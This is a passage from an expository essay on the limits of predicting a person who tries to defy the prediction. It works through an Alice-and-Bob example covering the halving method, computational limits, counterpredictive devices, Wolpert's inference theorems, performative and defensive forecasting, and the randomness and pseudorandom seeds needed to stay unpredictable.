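Alice can save a lot of time by stopping each program at Bob's own deadline. This also removes the need for Legg's number h, since she can count silence as "left". Suppose she knows that Bob is one of N programs. Each day she runs all the candidates that have been right so far, predicts what most of them do, and then crosses out those that turn out to be wrong. Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ are left. Bob's own program always survives,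 so N/2ᵐ can't fall below 1, and therefore

m ≤ log₂ N.

This procedure, called the halving method, requires little evidence. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, but Alice makes at most 100 mistakes in finding one that predicts Bob.

Sterkenburg proves a more general bound for averages of probability forecasts. He scores a forecaster's error as −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A correct forecast made with certainty has zero error, and a 50% forecast has an error of one bit. On any sequence of outcomes, the total error of an equally weighted average of N forecasters is at most log₂ N bits more than that of any one of them. If one forecaster is perfect, the average can therefore give the correct door a probability of 50% or less at most log₂ N times, which is the halving bound again. If none is perfect, Alice's average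 still does nearly as well as her best model of Bob.

Alice can't run all the candidate programs in time. She needs a forecast by noon, but even if she could test 10¹⁸ programs a second, running each of the 2.5 × 10³⁰ candidates once would take about 80,000 years. The table shows how quickly the time grows and how much a machine a million times faster would reduce it.

| Longest program considered | Candidates | Most mistakes | First pass at 10¹⁸ programs a second | First pass on a machine a million times faster |
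|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 60 | 2.3 seconds | 2.3 microseconds |
| 80 bits | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 80 | 28 days | 2.4 seconds |
| 100 bits | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 80,000 years | 29 days |
| 120 bits | 2.7 × 10³⁶ | 120 | 84 billion years | 84,000 years |

A million times more computing power lets Alice consider programs 20 bits longer, which is two or three typed characters. Even a 100-bit program is only about twelve characters long, and a program that describes a human being is surely vastly longer. More computing power therefore won't let a predictor succeed if it starts with no information about people and tries every possible program.

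A real predictor has to start with a much shorter list, chosen using knowledge about people. Suppose Alice assumes that Bob's choice depends only on his last three choices, which is one of Carnap's laws of finite span. There are eight possible histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. She can run them all almost instantly, and if she is right about Bob, she makes at most eight mistakes.

If Bob goes right on prime-numbered days, however, none of the 256 rules fits. He goes left, right, left on days 4, 5 and 6, and then right on day 7. He goes left, right, left again on days 6, 7 and 8, but then left on day 9, so by then Alice has crossed out every rule on her list. She can add rules about the date, and more computing power lets her add many more, but she has to think of the right kind of rule. Her list is the inductive bias that Sterkenburg says no learning method can avoid.

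Even a few mistakes can do serious harm, because the halving bound limits how many there are but not when they come. Two candidates may agree for ten years and differ on the one day that matters. A badly timed mistake does little harm in a penny game, but it could be disastrous if the predictor is supposed to stop an engineered plague.

### A cheap guess at the forecast

Bob may be able to outguess Alice without repeating her whole calculation. With two doors, he only needs to know which one she forecasts, and he can try to guess that. If his guess matches her forecast 70% of the time and he always does the opposite, she is right only 30% of the time and loses an average of 0.4 of a penny a round. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that must get every case right, including the hardest. Lloyd's wife predicted the result of his long deliberations with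 almost no computation. Perhaps Bob can do the same to Alice, for example by noticing that she usually expects him to repeat what he did the day before.

This is a good objection to the idea that a weaker mind can never guess what a stronger one will say. But it doesn't let Bob defeat the predictor, because "guess the forecast and do the opposite" is also a program, and it runs within his limited number of steps. Legg notes that any computable sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the program that generates it. The predictor runs that program and reads off the next symbol. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) uses the same property, that a universal machine can reproduce any program's output from a description of the program and its input.

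So Alice runs Bob's guessing rule and writes down the opposite of its guess, just as she did with his rough copy of her model. His rule may have matched 70% of her forecasts before she took it into account, but now it matches none, and she wins a penny every round.

Bob can foresee this and reverse his guess again, but that only adds a line to his program, and Alice runs the longer program. If each extra layer of reasoning takes him 100 steps and he has time for 1,000, he can go ten layers deep. If Alice has a million steps, she can follow all ten layers and write down the door he ends up choosing. A rule that learns from her past mistakes doesn't help him, because what it has learned depends on the record of earlier rounds, which Alice also has.

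Bob has a better chance if he keeps his rule secret. Suppose he picks one of a million guessing rules, and Alice knows the list but not his choice. With the halving method, she makes at most 19 mistakes in total. If each rule takes 1,000 steps, running all million takes a billion steps a round, plus the overhead of simulating them, which a laptop can easily handle. A longer list takes more computation, but Bob has to be able to invent and follow the rules. If he keeps switching between rules, his method for deciding when to switch is also part of his program, unless he decides at random.

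Krumm and Müller conjecture, but haven't proved, that for most programs a universal machine can get the output only through some form of step-by-step simulation. If they are right, Alice must usually do at least as much calculation as Bob does to make his guess. She can do that easily if she has far more computing power than he does.

Alice also needs to know the rule's inputs. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John Smith, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. They suppose that a machine scans his apartment, body and brain with perfect accuracy the night before, and that a computer then simulates them. A fast enough computer can finish the simulation before he gets up. But if Alice has no scan and knows only his rule, which is to make the omelette if he thinks of his wife, she can't predict his breakfast however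 fast she runs the rule, because she doesn't know whether he will think of his wife.

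## When the person learns the prediction without computing it

Alice's faster machine helps her only while Bob doesn't know the prediction on the card. If somebody reads it to him at five to twelve, he doesn't need the 114 years it would take him to calculate it. He hears "left" and goes right. Reversing the prediction takes him a single step, however fast her computer is.

### A box that flashes the wrong colour

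In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they feed it "red", it flashes green. She calls this a counterpredictive device, and it would be easy to build.

If Alice has the box's full wiring diagram, she can predict its output correctly every time, as long as her prediction isn't the input. When Carol types in "green", for example, Alice can write "red" on a card and keep it to herself. But if Alice's own prediction goes into the box, she has to know what she will predict before she can work out what the box will do, and each answer she reaches changes the input. Whether she announces "red" or "green", the box will produce the other one.

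When Bob has to compute the forecast himself, the result depends on who can finish in time. In Ismael's case, the person learns the forecast without computing it. Her predictor can have unlimited time, computing power and information about the past, and it still fails because the person reacts after the forecast is made. More computing power can make the forecast arrive earlier, but Alice would need it to arrive after the reaction.

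She makes a related criticism of Lloyd, who traced our feeling of freedom to the work it takes to calculate a decision in advance. A person who could quickly calculate their own decision could still look at the result and do something else, so the limits of computation aren't needed to explain why they feel free.

Unlike the box, a person has to understand the forecast and want to prove it wrong. Scriven pointed out that publishing a prediction defeats it only when the audience understands it and has both a motive and the means to respond. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist Wolpert (2007) gives the example of someone who watches an encrypted video of a falling tree but can't decrypt it, and so hasn't observed the tree fall. Alice could likewise hand Bob her forecast in a cipher he can't break and give him the key at one o'clock. He would have the card all morning and learn nothing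 from it. A compute gap can protect a forecast in this way, but only until Bob gets the key.

### Whether the box refutes determinism

Philosophers have mostly discussed the box as a puzzle about determinism. If the past fixes the future, Laplace's all-knowing intellect should know which light will flash, but if it has to tell the box, it will be wrong. Ismael compares this to a time-travel story by the philosopher John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if the rocket detects the returning probe. The rocket therefore fires the probe if and only if it doesn't fire it.

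Her explanation is that nothing inside the universe can know the universe's total state. However many past events a predictor has recorded, an influence it hasn't recorded could still arrive in time to change the outcome. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some causes of what happens here tomorrow can't have affected anything here today. Determinism therefore doesn't imply that the world could contain a perfect predictor.

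That seems true, but it isn't why Alice fails. She can't announce the right colour even if she puts the box on a table, shields it from outside influences and learns everything relevant about its switch and battery.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, makes a harsher criticism along these lines. In his version, Laplace's demon signals its prediction by pressing a green or a red button, and the green button turns on the red bulb. No predictor could succeed at this task, however much it knew, because signalling the prediction makes it false. Syrakos would like people to have free will and be more than physical systems, but he concludes that the puzzle is no evidence for this and shows nothing about determinism either.

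Syrakos thinks Rummens and Cuypers, who distinguished predictors inside the universe from observers outside it, were mostly right. He is more critical of the philosopher Gijsbers, who compared the puzzle to the halting problem, which sets no time limit. Syrakos imagines simulating his own body to find out whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If he hadn't said it after a thousand simulated years, he still wouldn't know whether he would say it in year 1,001. This difficulty doesn't arise with the box, because it flashes at a known time.

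Syrakos also notes that pressing the green button counts as predicting "green" only by convention. If everybody agreed that the green button stood for "red", the demon's predictions would all come true. This trick works on a box that responds to buttons, but it wouldn't work for long on Bob, because he responds to what Alice means and would learn the new convention.

The critics are right about determinism, but their point doesn't help a predictor that has to reveal its forecasts, because Alice can't announce a correct forecast to the box under any account of determinism.

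### Wolpert's two theorems

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proves a more general result about any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it is part of. Let u stand for a complete history of the universe. The device has a setup X(u), which includes the question somebody has put to it, and a conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Both depend on u because the device is itself part of the universe. Let Γ(u) be the fact in question, such as which door Bob takes. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is some setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

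Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

This is an easy standard to meet, since a device gets credit even if it is right by accident. The first theorem is that every device still fails to infer something. For the proof, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. One of the questions the device must be able to answer is then "Is Y equal to −1?", which means "Will your answer be no?" A correct answer requires Y = 1 exactly when Y = −1, which no history can satisfy, so no setup lets the device answer correctly.

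Suppose somebody asks the device whether Bob will go through the left door, and Bob reads the answer before he chooses. He goes left if the answer is "no" and doesn't if it is "yes", so either answer will be wrong.

Wolpert emphasizes that the theorem holds regardless of the device's computing power or the laws of physics. It would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for a device that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. Adding a second device to cover the first one's blind spot doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own blind spot. The theorem applies even if the device answers after the event, or if someone has already entered the correct value into it.

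These last two cases show that the theorem concerns the relation between a device and its own answer, not foresight specifically. It prevents Alice from correctly predicting Bob's choice only if his choice depends on her answer. If she seals her forecast and Bob goes left because he likes the left-hand door, the theorem doesn't stop her from being right. Wolpert also notes that a second device may be able to infer what the first one can't, as Alice can when Carol feeds the box. He says that Laplace was wrong, which is true if Laplace meant that a predictor inside the universe could correctly answer every question about its future. But the theorem allows for a predictor that is right about every choice people make without learning its forecasts.

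The second theorem is that two devices can't each infer the other's conclusions if people can set them up independently. If they could, Alice's device would have a setup that made its answer always match Bob's, and Bob's device would have one that made its answer always the opposite of Alice's. Since the setups are independent, some history includes both, and in that history the two answers would have to be both the same and different. So among any number of independent predictors, at most one can infer all the others.

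### Giving a forecast away by acting on it

A predictor that never announces its forecast can still reveal it by acting on it, and then it faces the same problem as the demon with the buttons. Scriven's insurance agent revealed his forecast by refusing to cover the driver. Or suppose Alice has one sentry to guard a compound with a north gate and a south gate. She predicts that Bob will come to the north gate and posts the sentry there. Bob sees this from a hill and goes to the south gate. Moving the sentry wouldn't help, because Bob would see that too.

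How much Alice reveals depends on how much her actions vary with her forecasts. If she always posts the sentry at the north gate, Bob learns nothing about what she expects from seeing the sentry there, although he still has a reason to go south. If she has two sentries and always posts one at each gate, she reveals nothing, but she also has no use for a forecast. A forecast is useful to her only if a different one would lead her to act differently, and Bob can observe that difference.

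The best defence also depends on whether the attacker can see it. In Scriven's missile-defence example, the defender did best to mass every interceptor at one of two cities. But if the attacker can see where they are, he attacks the other city and the interceptors are useless. Scriven estimated that dividing the interceptors between the cities would have a 95% chance of failing. The defender should still divide them, because a 5% chance of success is better than none.

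A guard doesn't always lose when its forecast is false. If the driver takes more care after the agent's refusal and has no accident, the agent's forecast was wrong and everyone is better off. Alice would be equally happy if Bob saw a sentry and went home, but an avoider who sees the sentry and attacks somewhere else is a problem for her.

She has several ways to respond, and computing power helps with some much more than others.

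**Secrecy.** She can hide the sentry inside a gatehouse. Bob then has to calculate where the sentry is, and her advantage in computing power protects her again. But a hidden sentry doesn't deter anyone, and many countermeasures, such as closing a scientist's laboratory, can't be hidden from the people they affect.

**Decoys.** Alice can put a dummy in uniform at each gate every night and hide the real sentry behind one of them, so that Bob sees the same thing whatever she has forecast. If he always avoids a gate with a visible guard, she can steer him to the real sentry by putting a dummy at the south gate and hiding the sentry at the north gate. If he suspects a trap, she has to work out how many layers deep he will reason, and her computing power gives her an advantage there. But decoys also require resources that computing power can't supply. A dummy is cheap, but closing ten laboratories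 to hide which one is under suspicion would be very expensive.

**Delay.** Suppose the road to the compound forks, and Bob can't turn back after the fork but needs another ten minutes to reach either gate. If the sentry can get to either gate in four minutes, Alice can wait until Bob has passed the fork and still have six minutes to spare. She hardly needs a forecast, and philosophers may doubt that this is prediction, but it puts the sentry in the right place. If the sentry needs twelve minutes, she has to send him two minutes before Bob reaches the fork, when Bob can still react. A faster computer shortens the time she takes to decide but not the time the sentry takes to walk. Sometimes there is no time to act after a decision becomes irreversible. A pathogen, for example, may already be in the air by the time someone has irreversibly decided to release it.

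**Saving the advantage.** Alice can also follow Scriven's advice about secret data and wait for a large gain. Suppose she could stop five $2,000 burglaries, but doing so would show Bob how good her forecasts are and cause him to watch her sentries before a $50,000 burglary. She should let the five happen, since stopping them would save only $10,000. While she waits, she can secretly test her forecasts against what people do. This strategy suits a guard whose main purpose is to prevent a single catastrophe. However, the guard must allow smaller harms it could have prevented, and when it finally acts, it will have no public record to justify its actions.

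These methods mostly work by keeping Bob from learning the forecast in time to use it. A predictor that can't do that must make a forecast that will still be true after he learns it.

### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term "performativity" for a prediction's influence on the thing it predicts. A traffic app that reports an empty road can cause drivers to fill it. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video, and so displays it prominently, makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

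The first formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. They showed that a public forecast can take people's reactions into account and still be right. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people have reacted to it, with both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if

p = R(p).

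A forecast that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. At least one exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve for R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

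Suppose Alice publishes the probability p that Bob will go left. He is inclined to go left, but less so the more confidently she predicts it, so he goes left with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. The fixed point, where p = 0.8 − 0.5p, is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. If she publishes "53%", he goes left on about 53% of days.

If Alice doesn't know how Bob reacts, she may be able to find the fixed point by trial and error. She publishes 0% for a month and finds that he goes left on 80% of days. She then publishes each month's result as the next month's forecast, and gets 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%. The forecasts approach 53.3% because each error is half the size of the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same procedure in machine learning, where developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that the previous version has influenced. They prove that the procedure converges if the data respond weakly enough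 to the model and certain technical conditions hold.

Now suppose Bob uses Scriven's strategy against probability forecasts. If Alice publishes a probability p that he will go left, he goes left with probability 1 − p, so only a forecast of 50% is correct. Alice can no longer find it by trial and error, because publishing 80% makes the probability 20%, and publishing 20% makes it 80% again. She can calculate it if she knows how he reacts, but a 50% forecast doesn't help anyone predict which door he will take.

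Finally, suppose Bob is a strict contrarian who goes left whenever Alice's published probability that he will go left is below 50%, and goes right otherwise. His actual probability of going left is 100% if she publishes 49.9% and 0% if she publishes 50%. No fixed point exists, because his actual probability never equals the published one.

The table shows what Alice earns in matching pennies if she publishes the fixed point and bets on the likelier door. The strict contrarian has no fixed point, so against him she publishes any prediction she likes.

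| Probability that Bob goes left | Forecast that stays true | Alice's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.5p | 53.3% | 0.07 of a penny |
| 1 − p | 50% | 0 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | −1 penny |

Even in the first case, a truthful public forecast is worth very little. Alice would earn much more, 0.6 of a penny a round, by publishing "0%", which makes Bob go left 80% of the time, and secretly betting on the left-hand door. This would work only until Bob noticed that her published forecasts were false.

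Scriven objected that people had overstated Simon's result, because reactions to election forecasts can jump. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a forecast, but supporters making up 4% of the electorate will desert him if they see a forecast that he will win. He then gets 48% if he is forecast to win and 52% otherwise, so no forecast is right. If only 1% would desert, a forecast of 51% would be correct, because he would still win without them. Scriven thought such jumps were plausible at exactly 50%, since the predicted winner changes there.

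Scriven's other objection was that Simon's forecaster needs two facts the voters lack: how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. He thought neither was very hard to discover. A single rich contrarian could pay for his own poll, work out the forecast and defeat it.

Large groups can still be easier to forecast publicly than individuals. Suppose a thousand strict contrarians each go left only if the published share of people going left is below their personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Someone with a threshold of 30%, for example, goes left if the published share is below 30%. If Alice publishes the share p, a share of about 1 − p goes left. That share falls gradually as p rises and matches p at one half, so "half of them will go left" is a correct public forecast. If she knows the thresholds, she can also list in private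 which half it will be. This kind of public forecast fails when the thresholds bunch together, as Scriven expected them to around the vote share needed to win an election.

### Staying calibrated against a contrarian

No single forecast about the strict contrarian is right, and if Alice calculates her forecasts from past outcomes by a fixed rule, they won't be calibrated over many rounds either. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no such rule can stay calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, and Philip Dawid gave the strict contrarian as a simple example. Bob always goes left on days when Alice publishes 30% and never does on days when she publishes 70%.

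Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can escape this by choosing forecasts at random. Bob may know how likely Alice is to pick each number, but he has to choose his door before he sees which number she picked.

In one simple version, Alice uses only whole percentages and keeps a tally for each. Each time she publishes p, she adds 1 − p to its tally if Bob goes left and subtracts p if he goes right. A positive tally means the percentage has been too low, and a negative tally means it has been too high. The tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, so either some percentage has a tally of zero, and she can publish it, or the tally changes from positive to negative between two neighbouring percentages.

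Suppose the tally for 49% is +2 and the tally for 50% is −2. Alice tosses a fair coin to decide which percentage to publish. (If one tally were closer to zero, she would bias the coin towards its percentage.) If Bob goes left, either the first tally moves 0.51 further from zero or the second moves 0.50 closer, with equal probability. If he goes right, either the first moves 0.49 closer or the second moves 0.50 further away, again with equal probability. Whichever way he goes, the expected increase in the total error is only 0.005, so he can't do any real damage. Alice can reduce the remaining error by using a finer scale than whole percentages.

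The method works only if Bob doesn't see the number in time. If he reads "49%" he goes left, and if he reads "50%" he goes right, so both tallies move away from zero. Randomizing protects Alice because it keeps a little of her prediction secret from Bob.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting in 2005. The method chooses each forecast to correct the errors of earlier ones, without trying to anticipate the future. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes methods of this kind, whose guarantees hold even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

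In the simplest case, the forecaster only has to make the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that it can do this by forecasting 0 in the first round and the previous outcome in every later round. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. Against the strict contrarian, Alice publishes a 0% chance that he goes left, so he goes left. She then publishes 100%, so he goes right, and the pattern repeats. After a thousand rounds, her average forecast is 50% and he has gone left 50% of the time, so she passes the test perfectly even though every forecast was as wrong as it could be.

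More demanding tests also weight each error by features of the forecast, such as its size. Let y be 1 if Bob goes left and 0 if he goes right, so that today's error is y − p, and let E be the running total of past errors. Adding today's error gives

(E + y − p)² = E² + 2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

If Alice chooses p so that the middle term can't be positive whatever Bob does, the squared total grows by at most 1 a round. After T rounds the total is at most √T, so the average error is at most 1/√T. When past errors are weighted by their similarity to today's case, she looks for a p at which the weighted errors add up to zero. If there is none, publishing 0% or 100% works. Perdomo and Recht find p by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where it could be and takes very little computing power.

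Suppose the test requires both Alice's errors and her errors multiplied by the forecast to average out to about zero. The strict contrarian goes left whenever her forecast is below 50%, which makes it too low, and right whenever it is above 50%, which makes it too high. Both averages can be near zero only if her forecasts are mostly close to 50%. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound implies that their average distance from 50% is at most about 3.2 percentage points.

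This doesn't contradict Oakes, because the test treats 49.9% and 50.1% as almost the same forecast. Alice would immediately fail a test that separated the days with forecasts below 50% from the rest. Simon required people's reactions to be continuous, whereas here the test has to be. If Alice bets on the door that her published forecast makes more likely, she still loses a penny every round.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, applies these methods to forecasts about a population, such as each patient's risk of heart disease, where the forecast affects the treatment and so the outcome. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The forecaster runs a method like the one above for n rounds and saves the rule it used in each. For each later person,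 it publishes the forecast from a saved rule picked at random. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The algorithms he uses again rely on tests that change smoothly with the forecast.

Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can pass every test of calibration and yet explain none of the variation in what people do. Suppose Bob is suggestible and goes left with exactly the probability that Alice publishes. Alice is perfectly calibrated whether she publishes 50% or 100%, but at 50% she knows nothing about which door he will take, while at 100% she is right every day. If she always publishes 50%, she can't learn from her data that she could do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

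If Bob is suggestible, more than one forecast would come true if Alice published it, so she can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Ismael makes this point by asking an oracle, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Any answer is correct, so the oracle can give the one whose effects it prefers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. More computing power can't give Alice a true public forecast about a strict contrarian, but it could help her work out which of many self-fulfilling forecasts about suggestible people would serve her best. Her record would be equally accurate whichever she chose.

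## Choosing at random, and what the predictor can still do

Bob can also defy Alice without finding out what she has written. He tosses a fair coin at one minute to noon and goes left if it lands heads and right if it lands tails. Suppose Alice writes "left" with probability q. She is right if she wrote "left" and the coin lands heads, or if she wrote "right" and it lands tails, so her chance of being right is

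q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

The q cancels out, so no amount of calculation helps Alice unless she knows something that bears on how the coin will land. Scriven recommended this strategy to avoiders who know that somebody has made a prediction but not what it is. He admitted that dice are predictable in principle, but thought that a quantum device isn't, on the view of quantum theory he considered best supported. People who try to choose at random in their heads tend to fall into patterns, so Scriven was too optimistic in thinking that they could easily invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel.

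If Bob tosses a coin, he sometimes takes the door he likes less. In the earlier example, there was $10 behind the left-hand door and $4 behind the right-hand one, and surprising Alice was worth $7 to him. A coin toss gives him an average of $7 from the doors and surprises her half the time, which adds $3.50. The total is $10.50 whatever she predicts, slightly more than the $10 he would get by going left as expected. If surprising her is worth only $5, the coin gives him $9.50 and he should go left. The break-even point is $6, the difference between the two doors. This is also Scriven's threshold for being contrapredictive, so with two doors, his proof covers exactly the people who gain by tossing a coin.

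### Running out of random bits

Each fair toss gives Bob one random bit, so playing a thousand rounds of matching pennies this way takes a thousand bits. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if Bob plays n rounds with only (1 − g)n random bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least g pennies a round from him on average.

Suppose Bob has three choices to make and only two coin tosses. He uses the tosses on the first two days. On the third day he goes left if his first two choices were the same and right if they were different. On any single day he is equally likely to take either door, and knowing one of his choices doesn't help Alice guess another. But once she has seen two of them, she knows the third. On average, she breaks even on the first two days and wins a penny on the third. That is a third of a penny a round, which matches the fraction of the tosses Bob was missing.

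The general proof works the same way. Alice knows Bob's program but not how his coins landed. She lists what he would do for every possible set of tosses, which gives 2 to the power (1 − g)n strategies. She then applies the halving method, betting each round with the majority of the remaining strategies.

To see how much she wins, Budinich and Fortnow keep a score, which is her winnings so far minus log₂ of the number of strategies left. It starts at −(1 − g)n. If a fraction p of the remaining strategies agree on the likelier door, the score rises in that round by an average of

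(2p − 1) + [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The first part is the money she expects to win, and the second is the number of bits by which she expects to shorten the list. If the strategies are evenly split, she wins nothing on average but halves the list, so the score rises by 1. If they all agree, she wins a penny and learns nothing, so the score again rises by 1. In between, it rises by more. For example, when three quarters agree, she wins half a penny and removes 0.81 bits on average, for a total of 1.31. After n rounds the expected score is therefore at least n − (1 − g)n, or gn. Her winnings can't be lower than the score, because at least one strategy always remains.

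With 1,000 rounds and 600 random bits, g is 0.4. Alice starts with 2⁶⁰⁰ strategies, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Her score starts at −600 and ends at an average of at least 400, so on average she wins at least 400 pennies, or 0.4 a round, and is right at least 70% of the time. The halving method's guarantee would be useless here, because it covers the worst possible luck and so allows up to 600 mistakes. When Bob's tosses are fair, she picks the wrong door only half the time when her list is evenly split, and she makes at most 300 mistakes on average.

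Bob can limit her to exactly this by tossing a coin for the first 600 rounds and then going left every time. She is then right in about 300 of the first 600 rounds and in all of the last 400. He can't do better by spreading the tosses out, because each missing bit costs him at least a penny on average.

Bob might have plenty of coins that are biased. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extended the theorem to this case by measuring randomness as entropy, which is the expression in square brackets above. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss. If Bob relies on it for every choice, then by the theorem Alice can win at least 0.53 of a penny a round. She can win 0.8 of a penny by always betting on heads, so the theorem's minimum can be well below what she actually earns.

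They also proved a similar result for every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Playing rock-paper-scissors perfectly takes about 1.58 random bits a round, and a player who is short by some fixed fraction will lose a fixed amount per round on average to a good enough opponent. The result doesn't carry over to games in which both sides can gain. In one of their examples, two players cooperate without randomizing until the last round, when they toss a coin, because each would punish the other for cheating. An avoider and a guard with some interests in common might also need few coin tosses.

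### A short secret seed

Alice's strategy against the player with 600 bits requires her to work through 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possibilities, which no real predictor could do. So it matters here, as it rarely has until now, whether Alice has unlimited computing power or just vastly more than Bob.

Bob can exploit the difference with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. Nobody with limited computing power can tell a good generator's output from coin tosses. The generator's security depends on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

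Budinich and Fortnow describe one way to build a generator. Bob tosses coins to get a random number x. He applies a one-way function f to it, applies f again to the result, and continues until he has as many numbers as he needs. He uses the numbers in reverse order, one a day. A second part of the seed determines which binary digits of each number he looks at, and he goes left if an even number of them are 1s. Anyone who had today's number could get yesterday's by applying f, but would have to reverse f to get tomorrow's. Alice has even less information, because she sees only which door he takes.

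Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a sequence passes every feasible test of randomness if and only if no feasible program can correctly predict its next bit noticeably more than half the time. So if Alice could profit steadily from Bob with a feasible amount of calculation, her method would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow used this to show that two players limited to feasible calculations can come very close to equilibrium with few random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. In very long games, the number of random bits can be as small as the square root of the number of rounds, or smaller.

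Hubáček and colleagues proved a converse for other games of pure conflict. If there are no one-way functions, a feasible program can beat any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But their proof guarantees an advantage in only one round, and they leave open whether such a program could win a steady amount.

Suppose Bob's seed is 256 coin tosses long. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If Alice can try 10³⁰ seeds a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10³⁹ years. A computer a million times faster would still take 4 × 10³³ years, and Bob could cancel out the speedup by tossing the coin 20 more times.

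A quantum computer would help her more. The number of steps in Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, so it needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit seed. At 10³⁰ steps a second, that takes about 11 years. If Bob doubles the seed to 512 bits, she is back to 2²⁵⁶ steps, which take 4 × 10³⁹ years. Generating the longer seed takes him an hour at seven seconds a toss.

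These figures hold only if Alice has no better method than searching through the seeds. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a predictor much better at mathematics than people might find a shortcut for the function Bob was using. That seems a more realistic danger than a computer fast enough to try every seed. Bob can avoid it by tossing a coin for every choice instead of stretching a seed, and for a single important decision he needs only one toss.

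### How Bob can give the seed away

The seed has to come from a physical process. In Scientific American's *A quantum computing system's perfect randomness could keep your secrets safe*, the physicist Renato Renner explains that an ordinary computer "cannot just toss a coin", because everything its circuits do is basically predictable. If Bob's program takes its seed from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds. Alice can try them all in an instant, and with the halving method she makes at most 16 mistakes.

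Engineers make errors of this kind even when they know someone will try to exploit them. ScienceAlert's *Physicists Just Achieved 'Perfect Randomness' For The First Time Ever* gives two recent examples. In 2024 researchers found that PuTTY, a widely used program for connecting securely to other computers, had a flaw in how it generated random numbers for digital signatures. In 2025 AMD's Zen 5 processors turned out to have a fault that made their built-in random-number instruction return predictable values while reporting success.

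The seed also has to stay secret. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that anyone who discovers a pseudorandom generator's initial inputs can predict its output perfectly. Alice doesn't need 10³⁹ years to find the seed if Bob keeps it in a notebook and she has a camera over his desk. A single toss is easier to protect, particularly if he makes it at the last moment. If he tosses on Monday for a choice on Friday, she has four days to find out the result, and he may reveal it by how he prepares.

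Finally, Bob has to follow the coin. Suppose he always goes left when it lands heads, but when it lands tails he changes his mind one time in five, because he feels he has gone right too often or because he wants the $10. He then goes left 60% of the time, and Alice can win 0.2 of a penny a round on average by always betting that he will go left.

The table compares two predictors over 1,000 rounds. Both know Bob's program but not how his coins landed. The second can do any physically feasible calculation, but no others.

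| How Bob chooses | Accuracy with unlimited computing power | Accuracy with vast but limited computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A fair toss every round | 50% | 50% |
| 600 fair tosses, then always left | 70% | 70% |
| A generator with a secret 256-bit seed | at least 87% | about 50%, if the generator is secure |
| A generator seeded with the time of day | at least 99% | at least 99% |

### Certified randomness

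Bob might also worry that Alice has tampered with his random-number device. It could be giving him the output of a generator whose seed she knows, and no test of the numbers would show it. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a published book of random numbers. The numbers may have no pattern, but they are useless as secrets because other people have the book. Even a quantum device that no one has tampered with can have weaknesses, according to *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on new guidance from the European standards body ETSI.

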